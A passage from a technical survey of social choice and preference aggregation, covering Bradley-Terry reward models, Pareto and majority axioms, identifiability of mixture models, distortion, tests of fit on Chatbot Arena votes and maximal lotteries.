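Two raters give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, so they rank a, b, d, c. The third cares only about brevity and ranks d, c, b, a. All three prefer d to c. Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry reward to their 18 pairwise comparisons gives weights of about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for accuracy, so c gets a slightly higher reward than d.

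This happens because the raters disagree about every other pair, which keeps the fitted weights small. Within that limit, the weights mostly reflect comparisons with large feature differences, so the tiny difference between c and d has little influence. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. The reversal here, like those in the published proofs, is between two nearly identical responses. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show that reward models often reverse large unanimous preferences.

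One possible remedy is to use only the majority's preference on each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often replace the raters' labels with a majority vote before fitting. With free scores, this leads to Copeland's ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, a training loss based on majorities satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever some weights produce the majority order. However, every linear rule that uses only majorities violates Pareto efficiency.

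They therefore propose a rule that builds the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the alternatives that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most pairwise majorities. The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency, the majority criterion and a form of monotonicity for the winner, but it violates consistency. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it preserved the unanimous preference in every run, but the worse-off group's utility from the top-ranked alternative converged to the same value as under the Bradley-Terry fit.

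Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and ask whether a better model or better data would restore Pareto efficiency. Their voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each represented by a preferred direction in feature space. They think the axiom matters more here than with human raters, because a few principles agree more often than a large group of people. Pareto efficiency can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters.

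Changing the data helps in an idealised case. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters point in different directions. The fitted linear reward then satisfies Pareto efficiency, even for pairs that nobody compared. This is because each voter's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that voter's own direction. If the weights reversed a unanimous preference, one could rotate them closer to every voter and lower every voter's loss, so they could not have been the best fit. Rescaling all comparisons to the same length is easy, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting or new data.

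Pairwise majority consistency still fails in this setting, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. With two opposed principles, it would require the reward to follow the first completely if 51% of the votes favor it, and the second completely if only 49% do. A compromise often seems better.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that people's own rankings are linear. They let each response's reward deviate from the weighted sum and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. New responses have no such correction, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum itself for each verdict it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms.

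### When an axiom favours the less probable answer

Statisticians object that an axiom can force a group to choose an alternative that is probably wrong. Suppose that 21 doctors rank three treatments, 11 as A, B, C and 10 as B, C, A. The majority and Condorcet criteria both require A. But under the Mallows model with φ = 0.8, a doctor orders two neighbouring treatments correctly only 56% of the time. B is then the best treatment with probability 58%, and A with probability 41%.

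Defenders of the axioms can answer that the 58% figure is only as reliable as the model behind it. Here the ballots are evidence against that model. All 21 doctors rank B above C, which would happen less than once in 50,000 times at φ = 0.8. The best-fitting value is about 0.53, and at that value A is more likely than B to be best, by 55% to 45%. The objection therefore needs independent evidence that the doctors are as unreliable as φ = 0.8 implies, such as a record of their past errors. The conflict also tends to disappear as the number of voters grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, if votes follow the Mallows model, the Kemeny rule and both Bayes estimators all elect the true best alternative with probability approaching 1.

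A second answer is that an official who announces that φ is 0.8 and declares B the winner has overruled a majority because of a number that the voters did not choose and may be unable to check. Ge and colleagues add that when people differ in their values, there may be no correct answer.

This second answer is weak for the doctors, who share a goal and would presumably accept good evidence about their error rates. It is much stronger for an election or for the kidney exchange, where people can reasonably disagree about which patients should come first. Even then, the axioms do not determine a single rule, because voters who insist on consistency will end up with something like the Borda count, while those who insist on the Condorcet criterion will end up with something like Kemeny's rule.

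## First disagreement: one truth behind the votes, or voters who differ

Suppose a club decides among three proposals, A, B and C, by asking random members to compare two of them at a time. Half the members have Bradley-Terry log-scores of 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C, and the other half have the opposite scores. The first half prefer A to C 98% of the time and the second half only 2% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons with C. The other two pairs also come out at 50%. In a second club, every member is indifferent and chooses at random, so every pair comes out at 50% there too. No number of anonymous comparisons can therefore distinguish the two clubs.

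A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three proposals equal scores in both clubs, even though the clubs face very different decisions. In the first club, B is the obvious compromise, because choosing A or C gives half the members their least favourite proposal. In the second, the members could reasonably choose any of the three.

A larger vote averages out independent errors when voters are all trying to judge the same thing, but it doesn't average out differences of interest. If 51% of people want A and 49% want B, a larger vote only measures that split more precisely. Condorcet's model assumes a shared truth, and so does a Bradley-Terry score when we read it as a measure of quality. The axiomatic view is meant for voters whose interests differ. Random utility models fit either case, because their noise can represent error or differences in taste.

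### Mixture models

A mixture model allows for both differences and noise. It assumes several groups of voters, each with its own scores, and random error within each group. In the form that Fang and colleagues give for Bradley-Terry, the probability that i beats j is

Σ ω(h) σ(u(i,h) − u(j,h)), summed over the groups h,

where ω(h) is the share of voters in group h and u(i,h) is that group's score for i. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models averages the probabilities of whole ballots in the same way.

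Ideally, such a model would reveal how large each group is and what it wants. For a single population, the scores are identifiable once the comparison graph is connected and we fix the zero point. Mixtures are much harder. (Researchers ignore the trivial ambiguity that swapping the names of two groups changes nothing.)

A mixture model is strictly identifiable if no two different mixtures give the data the same distribution. It is generically identifiable if exceptions exist but have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, as a line has zero area. Shares and scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would hit an exception with probability zero.

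### What full rankings can reveal

Full rankings would easily distinguish the two clubs. If each half of the divided club follows a Plackett-Luce model, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A each make up 38% of the ballots, and the other four make up about 6% each. In the indifferent club, each of the six rankings makes up 17%.

But rankings of three alternatives do not always identify two groups. Suppose all voters are indifferent between B and C and differ only in how much they like A. The next table describes two possible electorates.

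| | share of voters | chance that they rank A first |
|---|---|---|
| first electorate, group 1 | 20% | 20% |
| first electorate, group 2 | 80% | 60% |
| second electorate, group 1 | 70% | 40% |
| second electorate, group 2 | 30% | 80% |

In both electorates, A is first on 52% of ballots, second on 29.3% and last on 18.7%. Since B and C are interchangeable, these figures determine the probability of each of the six possible ballots, so those probabilities are also the same in both electorates. Yet in the first electorate a fifth of the voters tend to prefer B and C to A, while in the second both groups like A best, so it is impossible to tell from the ballots whether the dissatisfied minority exists.

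This example follows a construction in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves that full rankings of n alternatives cannot strictly identify k groups if k is at least (n + 1)/2. Counting unknowns makes the bound plausible. When voters are indifferent among all the alternatives except A, the ballots provide only A's chances of taking each place, which amount to n − 1 independent figures. The mixture has 2k − 1 unknowns, namely A's strength in each group and k − 1 group shares. The unknowns outnumber the figures exactly when k is at least (n + 1)/2.

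Two groups are strictly identifiable with four or more alternatives, and the three researchers conjecture that their bound is also exact for larger numbers of groups. The bound for generic identifiability is much more generous. With n ≥ 6 alternatives, it allows up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups, where (n − 2)/2 is rounded down before taking the factorial.

| alternatives | strict identifiability fails from | generic identifiability holds up to at least |
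|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 groups | 2 groups |
| 8 | 5 groups | 6 groups |
| 10 | 6 groups | 24 groups |
| 12 | 7 groups | 120 groups |

These results affect how to interpret a fitted mixture. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four Plackett-Luce groups to an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four groups exceed the strict limit for five candidates, and that their generic result requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well, although nobody has shown that one does.

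### What pairwise comparisons can reveal

Anonymous pairwise comparisons contain less information because they don't show which answers came from the same person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that such data never strictly identify two or more groups, however many alternatives there are.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how serious the ambiguity can be. There are two groups of equal size, and every voter gives all alternatives except A and B a strength of 1. In one version, the first group gives both A and B a strength of 3, and the second gives both a strength of 1/3. In the other version, the first group gives A a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1/3, and the second group does the reverse. All pairwise rates are 50% in both versions, so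 even an analyst who knew that there were two equal groups could not tell from these rates whether A and B appeal to the same group or to different ones.

But such cases are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is generically identifiable from pairwise rates if there are at least five alternatives. With n alternatives, each group has n − 1 free scores, and the share of voters in one group is also unknown, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 rates. Four alternatives give 7 unknowns but only 6 rates, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 rates.

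Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so the researchers turn the problem into a system of polynomial equations. They prove that if one suitable numerical case has only two solutions, the true one and the same one with the groups' names swapped, then almost every case has this property. They check such a case for five alternatives with computer algebra software and extend the result to more alternatives by induction. They leave open the case of three or more groups.

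The theorem also assumes that we know the rates exactly, but in real data even quite different groups of voters can be very hard to detect. Suppose that half the voters score a one point above b and score b and c equally, while the other half score a and b equally and score b one point above c. Overall, a beats b 61.6% of the time, b beats c 61.6% of the time, and a beats c 73.1% of the time. In a single Bradley-Terry population with the same first two rates, a would beat c 71.9% of the time. We would need about 16,000 comparisons of each pair for this discrepancy to reach two standard errors.

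The discrepancy is small because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in score, so averaging over the groups gives almost the same rates as one population with average scores. Repeated answers are much more informative. If each person chose between a and b on two separate occasions, fewer than 2,000 people would be enough to detect the split, because each person's two answers would be correlated.

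### Maximising the voters' total utility

Some theorists ask which winner would serve the voters best, rather than which answer is correct. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) assume that each voter has a utility for every alternative and ranks the alternatives by it. They aim to elect the alternative with the largest total utility, but the ballots are only indirect evidence of which one that is. Unlike a random utility model that sorts alternatives by estimated averages, this approach has no common score to recover, and the voters' different utilities are what matter.

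The approach assumes that such utilities exist, that we can compare them between people, and that their sum is the right goal. Boutilier and colleagues accept that not every election meets these conditions. The second is probably the hardest to meet, since ballots don't show how strongly anyone feels. For their worst-case results, they assume that each voter's utilities for the alternatives add up to 1.

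Many sets of utilities can produce the same ballots. The distortion of a rule on a profile is the largest ratio of the best alternative's total utility to the winner's, over all the utilities that match the ballots. For the five voters, electing A has a distortion of 3. In the worst case, B's two supporters care only about B and the other three voters are indifferent, so B has a total of 3 and A has 1. Electing B has a distortion of 5.5. In the worst case, A's three supporters care only about A and the other two voters are indifferent, so A has a total of 3.67 and B has 0.67.

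A cautious group that must name one winner should therefore elect A, but a lottery would give it a better guarantee. If it elects A with probability 55% and B with probability 45%, its expected total utility is at least 63% of the maximum, whatever the utilities are, so the distortion falls to 1.58.

Lotteries help more when there are many alternatives. Suppose half the voters put a first and half put b first. Whichever wins, its supporters may be indifferent while the other half care only about the loser, and with n alternatives the distortion is then n + 1. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a lottery can reduce the worst case to roughly order √n, and that no lottery can do much better on every profile.

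Their simpler lottery picks an alternative uniformly at random half of the time. Otherwise, it picks each alternative with probability proportional to its score, where a vote gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The lottery's distortion is at most 2√(n(ln n + 1)). With fewer than 15 alternatives, a purely random choice has a better guarantee, a distortion of at most n.

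### Average utilities and the Borda count

Worst cases are often far-fetched, so Boutilier and colleagues also study the average case. Suppose voters draw their utilities independently from one distribution that treats the alternatives alike. An alternative's expected utility to a voter then depends only on its place on that voter's ballot. The best rule on average awards each place points equal to its expected utility and elects the alternative with the most points.

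If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices among three alternatives have expected utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These values are equally spaced, so the best rule is the Borda count, as it is for any number of alternatives. For the five voters, B has an expected total of 3, A has 2.75 and C has 1.75. The cautious group elects A and the group that trusts these averages elects B, although both want to maximise total utility.

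B's victory depends on the uniform distribution. B wins only if the average utility of second place is more than a third of the way from that of last place to that of first. If each utility instead follows an exponential distribution, where large values are rare, it is exactly a third of the way, so A and B tie. With a more skewed distribution, A would win.

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extends the average-case result from the sum of utilities to a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean, the geometric mean (known as Nash welfare) and, at one extreme, the utility of the worst-off voter. For each average between the extremes, the best rule for large electorates still awards points by place. Under the geometric mean, the points are the expected logarithms of the utilities. With three alternatives and uniform utilities, if last place is worth 0 and first place 1,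 second place is worth 2/3 instead of 1/2, which increases B's lead over A.

As more weight goes to the worst-off voters, the points approach those of the veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places. Here that is B, which has none. As the weight shifts toward counting only the best-off voter, the points approach those of plurality, and A wins with three first places.

Both papers assume that voters' utilities are independent and that all rankings are equally likely before the vote, which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic. Under this assumption, one person's ballot is no evidence about anybody else's, the opposite of what Condorcet assumed. Yet the Borda count can be best in either model, because the decision rules for Condorcet's model approach it as voters become very unreliable. People who disagree about whether there is one truth behind the votes can therefore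 still choose the same voting rule.

A group that has a sample of real utilities can learn the points from it instead of assuming the special distribution. In experiments with simulated and real data, Boutilier and colleagues found that the learned points performed well, but so did the Borda count.

### One reward model for many annotators

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effect of this pooling when annotators differ in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions for the task.

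They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is their average probability of beating the other responses. This is the wins equation with probabilities in place of counts, and the result holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward function that can give each response any score, and a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Halpern and colleagues give a version for other ways of choosing responses, where a response's Borda count is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the same source.

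Real reward models do not meet these conditions. They learn from sparse comparisons and score all responses with a shared function, so their scores can reverse even a unanimous preference. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of pooled training but is not a reliable prediction for any particular pair of responses.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users lose 1 point of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 gain 20 points each. Mentioning it raises total utility by 320 points, but the pooled comparisons favour leaving it out by 80% to 20%. If the 20 users gained only 1 point each,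 the comparisons would be identical, but leaving it out would give the higher total utility.

No method can distinguish these two cases from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, for annotators who always choose the response they prefer. They also show that the reward ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response, as in the simplest random utility models. Divisive responses violate this condition.

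The Borda count can differ from the order by average utility even when the majority order matches it. In the five-voter example, suppose A's three supporters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other two voters value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The majority order and the order by average utility are both A, B, C, but the Borda count still puts B first. Departing from average utility is not always a fault. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, it could be dangerous to give the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

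They propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a variance, much like the normal model with free variances in the second view. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In this version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though the model was not given the instructions each annotator had received.

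The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. With another version of their method, which scored each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution, this happened for 13%. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The estimated spread is useful when caution is needed, but it does not show who disagrees or why.

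### Distortion in preference training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang apply distortion to such training in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), whose results Halpern and colleagues summarise. In the paper, each annotator assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry model in which a parameter η multiplies the difference in utility. If η is 5 and a person values one response at 1 and another at 0, the odds that they choose the first are about 148 to 1.

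An ideal fit without further constraints would choose the Borda winner. The worst-case distortion of that choice is at least about η for large η, and at most of order η². No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee less than about η/2. A maximal lottery achieves this bound. It picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, the pick wins at least as often as it loses against any other response. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so for the five voters it would select A. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without first fitting a reward.

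The guarantee gets worse as annotators become less noisy. When η is small, the probability of preferring one response rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so the pooled rates show which response has the larger total utility. When η is large, people nearly always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference, so the pooled rates no longer show this. Random error makes a single truth harder to find, but when voters differ, it provides the votes' only information about how strongly people prefer one response to another.

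A worst-case ratio does not show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines how the loss arises between particular participants and groups.

### Evidence that would settle a particular case

The easiest useful evidence to collect is a second answer from the same person. In the divided club, a member who compares A with C twice gives the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% in the indifferent club, so a few dozen members would be enough to tell the clubs apart. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so it is safer to ask about different pairs.

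Halpern and colleagues describe two recent papers showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types. One comparison per person is not enough even to choose fairly between two responses. If one response gives everyone a utility of 2 and the other gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the totals are equal, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person can't always distinguish this split population from one in which everyone is indifferent.

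Longer answers also help. Zhao and Xia prove that, with four or more alternatives, two Plackett-Luce groups are strictly identifiable if voters report their top three or rank sets of four. Combining top-two rankings with pairwise comparisons is also enough, as is recording voters' first choices from all sets of two, three and four alternatives. First choices from different sets can reveal second places. When a is removed from {a, b, c, d}, b gains the voters who rank a first and b second, so the increase in b's share of first choices is the share of voters with that ranking.

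If voters' identities or backgrounds are known, one can fit the model to each group separately and check whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Groups that an algorithm infers from pooled comparisons are weaker evidence that voters differ. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several reward models whose combined choices match the pooled rates. The method preserves the disagreement in the data, but the opposite-groups example shows that very different sets of models can match the same rates.

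Stable groups still do not prove that voters have different interests. Engineers who trained with two different textbooks might disagree consistently about which bridge design is strongest, and one camp would be wrong. We could test the bridges, or show both camps the same new evidence and see whether their answers converge. Housemates who disagree about a holiday, however, may learn all the same facts and still want different things.

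To maximise total utility, a group would also need to know how strongly its members feel. Halpern and colleagues cite work that uses response times as a clue to this. Economists can also measure a person's utilities by offering choices between gambles, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that this gives little basis for comparing utilities between people.

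## Second disagreement: whether real comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model

A single score per alternative may also describe the comparisons badly for reasons other than differences between voters. Suppose A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. Each alternative has 30 wins in 60 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit makes all three equally strong and predicts even odds for every pair. But in each pair, one alternative won two-thirds of the comparisons. If the comparisons followed a Bradley-Terry model, a misfit this large would occur less than once in 600 times.

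Hardly anyone thinks the model is exactly true. The dispute is about how large its errors are in real data and whether they change the ranking.

### What the model forbids

For n alternatives, the model fits n(n − 1)/2 win rates with n − 1 free scores. With three alternatives, this leaves one restriction, which is that the odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must multiply to 1. In the example they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With 129 alternatives, the model fits 8,256 win rates with 128 scores, which leaves 8,128 restrictions.

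Some violations are more serious than others. In a cycle, no ranking agrees with every majority. In the five-voter example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the vote shares violate strong stochastic transitivity. In a milder case, a beats b and b beats c 60% of the time each, and a beats c 63% of the time instead of the 69% that the Bradley-Terry model requires. One score per alternative can still fit these percentages, but only with a curve of a different shape. A test that rejects the Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't show that the data contain cycles.

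### Tests of fit

The 2025 test by Makur and Singh splits each pair's comparisons into two halves, fits scores to one half, and measures how far the win rates in the other half are from the fitted probabilities, with a correction for chance variation. The researchers simulate many data sets from Bradley-Terry models, with the same numbers of comparisons, to find out how large this distance can get when the model is true. They reject the model if the real distance exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. With n alternatives and k comparisons per pair, the smallest typical error in the model's probabilities that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so doubling the number of alternatives helps as much as doubling the comparisons per pair.

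Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, also set the threshold from the data. They find a cycle of results and reverse every result in it, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry likelihood. By making many such reversals, they produce data sets on which they can see how the test behaves when the model is true.

They applied the test to two sports. For one-day cricket between eight teams from 1999 to 2017, the test rejected the model over most time spans, partly because home teams have a large advantage. For fifteen American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted much better, but it failed when the data covered many seasons, presumably because the teams' strengths changed. Neither result is evidence of cycles, since adding a term for home advantage or letting scores change over time might make the model fit.

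Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested whether the Bradley-Terry model fits eight data sets, including chess, tennis, Go and votes on language models. They fitted scores to one part of the data, then added those scores as extra terms when fitting a new Bradley-Terry model to the rest. If the model were true, the extra terms would not improve the fit beyond chance. The extra terms improved the fit in all eight data sets, with p-values of 0.001 or less, though the test for language models used different extra terms.

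This test is narrower than it looks, because the fresh fit already includes the difference between two players' scores and the extra terms can add only an effect of their sum. That effect would be an advantage for the player listed first that depends on the level of play, such as White's advantage in chess if the data list White first, rather than a cycle. Tang and colleagues note that even weak forms of transitivity are hard to reject in most sports, because most pairs of players never meet.

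They also compared how well different methods predict the next game. Elo keeps one score per player. A looser method gives each player a vector of numbers and can represent cycles. The loosest uses the past win rate for each pair of players. The table shows the average of −log(probability the method gave to the actual result), so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.6931.

| data | competitors | games per competitor | Elo | vector ratings | each pair's own rate |
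|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| language models | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo predicts better in four of these five cases, although the tests reject the model behind it in all of them. Tang and colleagues explain this by the amount of data. A looser model can get closer to the truth eventually, but it has more numbers to learn, and with a few dozen games per player it mostly learns noise. Elo's long-run average loss, on the other hand, approaches that of the best fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if no such scores are exactly right. In Hearthstone, which has many games between few competitors, the vector ratings improve on a coin flip by about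 two and a half times as much as Elo does. (In Go they also beat Elo, but not TrueSkill, another method with one main score per player.)

The looser models also gain nothing in the row for language models. Those data are dense, so a shortage of votes is a less convincing explanation there.

### The ranking of language models

These votes come from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena or Arena.ai. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or for a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so the Bradley-Terry model can include terms for differences in both. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller ranking that copies the method, this "style control" has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, and the site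 rates answers that use web search separately.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of its votes against the other, and a lead of 5 points means that it should win 50.7%. Distinguishing 50.7% from an even split by two standard errors would take about 19,000 direct votes between the two models, so a small number of votes can easily reverse the order of neighbours on the list. Comparisons with other models add evidence, but only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how results combine.

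Makur and Singh applied their 2025 test to the chatbot votes, starting with the models that appeared most often. With only a few models, the test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of random splits of the data, but with 21 models it did so in about 60%. The test also records which answer the voter saw first, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count as misfit too.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, suspected that the Bradley-Terry model fails for closely related chatbots, such as two versions of the same one, and found much of the misfit there. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 untied votes between them, but their results against the same other chatbots imply only 60.3%.

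To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues let the log-odds between models i and j be

k × (u(i) − u(j)),

where k is 1 for unrelated models and the data determine its value for each kind of relative. They then repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025.

| pair | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
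| sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The 2025 estimates are less precise, but together they also differ from 1 (p = 0.004).

The explanation is the same as for the red and blue buses. Two versions of a chatbot share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter who likes one answer will probably like the other. In Thurstone's model, this shared noise cancels when we subtract one utility from the other, so a small difference in quality decides more of the votes. If noise is uncorrelated between unrelated models, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. The 2025 votes support this account, since pairs with more similar wording also had more decisive votes. But we can't tell from the votes whether the similarity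 works within each voter's judgement or arises because voters differ in what they like.

This can happen without a cycle, because the better of two related models still wins more often, but it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a new version has a score of 0.5, the old version 0 and an unrelated model −0.1, then with a k of 1.37 the new version beats the old one 66% of the time but beats the weaker, unrelated model only 65% of the time.

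The Bradley-Terry model fits comparisons between unrelated models very well. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in each pair's direct votes with the log-odds implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. If odds multiply, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the slope of the direct log-odds on the implied log-odds is 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model. Individual pairs still vary around the predictions more than chance would explain, with 1.7 times the expected variance in the older votes, so related models account for only part of the misfit.

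The evidence for cycles in these votes is weak. Bakshi and colleagues report that statistical models which allow cycles predict new votes almost no better than those that don't. Apparent cycles are easy to find, because when voters compare three equally good models, chance alone produces a cycle of majorities a quarter of the time.

Selective sampling is a separate concern. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others that documented uneven sampling and private testing of models on the site, but their own result doesn't seem to depend on these practices. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, k for versions rose to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99. Outside checks are also limited because the public data analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, and one person may have cast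 many votes. Tests that treat one person's votes as independent overstate the evidence.

### Changing the curve

One remedy keeps a score for each alternative but learns the curve relating score differences to win probabilities from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with an ordinary fit and sorts the pairs by score difference. The observed win rates should rise along this list. Wherever they fall, the method merges neighbouring pairs and gives them their average rate, until no falls remain. It then refits the scores to the resulting curve and repeats the process. The training error never increases, but too many rounds overfit, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by testing on held-out data.

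Yamasaki tried the method on one season each of English football, American baseball and professional tennis. It slightly improved the ranking of held-out pairs in most cases. With nine-tenths of the football pairs used for fitting, the rank correlation with the held-out results rose from 0.41 to 0.42. Some of this gain comes from flat stretches in the learned curve, where the method treats two teams as tied. Win probabilities improved mainly when data were scarce or, in tennis, when there were many players.

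The method can't represent a cycle, because an alternative with a higher score always has at least an even chance of beating one with a lower score. It also can't fix the problem with related chatbots, where the same score difference corresponds to different odds for different pairs.

### Models that allow cycles

Vector ratings can reproduce a cycle exactly. In one common form, each alternative has a score u and also a point (x, y) in the plane, and the log-odds of i over j are

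u(i) − u(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

The last two terms change sign when i and j swap places, as log-odds must. The model reproduces the opening example if all three scores are zero and A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius about 0.89. The extra terms then together equal log 2 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in each case.

This model requires two more numbers per alternative, or more if the points have more dimensions. Fang and colleagues describe a related approach that estimates the whole table of win probabilities at once and assumes the table has some simpler structure. Such models are worth the added complexity where real cycles are likely, as in games where each strategy has a natural counter. The results above suggest that real cycles are likely in Hearthstone but not in the Arena votes.

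### Maximal lotteries

A group can also rank alternatives without estimating scores. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking methods from social choice that need no noise model. It starts from the maximal lottery, a random choice among the alternatives that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. Such a lottery always exists, and linear programming finds it quickly.

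In the opening example, the lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third. Condorcet's sixty voters prefer a to b by 6 votes, b to c by 24 and c to a by 10. When three alternatives form a cycle like this, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 60%, b gets 25% and c gets 15%. With these probabilities, the lottery's average margin against each alternative is zero. Against a, for instance, b loses by 6 and c wins by 10, and 0.25 × 6 equals 0.15 × 10. The lottery gives most of the probability to a, which the Kemeny ranking puts last.

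Exact copies don't distort a maximal lottery, because the original and its copies share the probability the original would have had alone. That is attractive for a leaderboard full of near-identical chatbots. But Khalaf and colleagues define the method using each pair's margin as a share of that pair's votes, so a pair with three votes counts as much as one with three thousand. The method also doesn't produce a ranking.

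On the pooled Arena votes, the maximal lottery gives all probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means that no other model had a majority against it. Khalaf and colleagues cite studies that find non-transitive preferences in this area, but their own pooled data has no cycle at the top.

The reported gains come from a different method, the robust lottery, which maximises the worst result when the mix of voters may change. With voters grouped by the language of their prompts, it spreads the probability over four models and does better in the least favourable group, but modestly worse in the most favourable ones. The gap between its win rates on the votes used to compute it and on held-out votes also fell from about 6 points to about 2. These results show a gain in fairness and stability between groups, but provide little evidence about whether pooled votes fit the Bradley-Terry model.

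### Can a wrong model give the right order?

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can concede that the tests reject it and still trust its ranking. When every pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood ranks by total wins, and strong stochastic transitivity is enough to make that order correct given enough comparisons. But the choice of algorithm matters, because Makur and Singh show that scores from a spectral method can disagree with the Borda count even when the misfit is only of order 1/√n.

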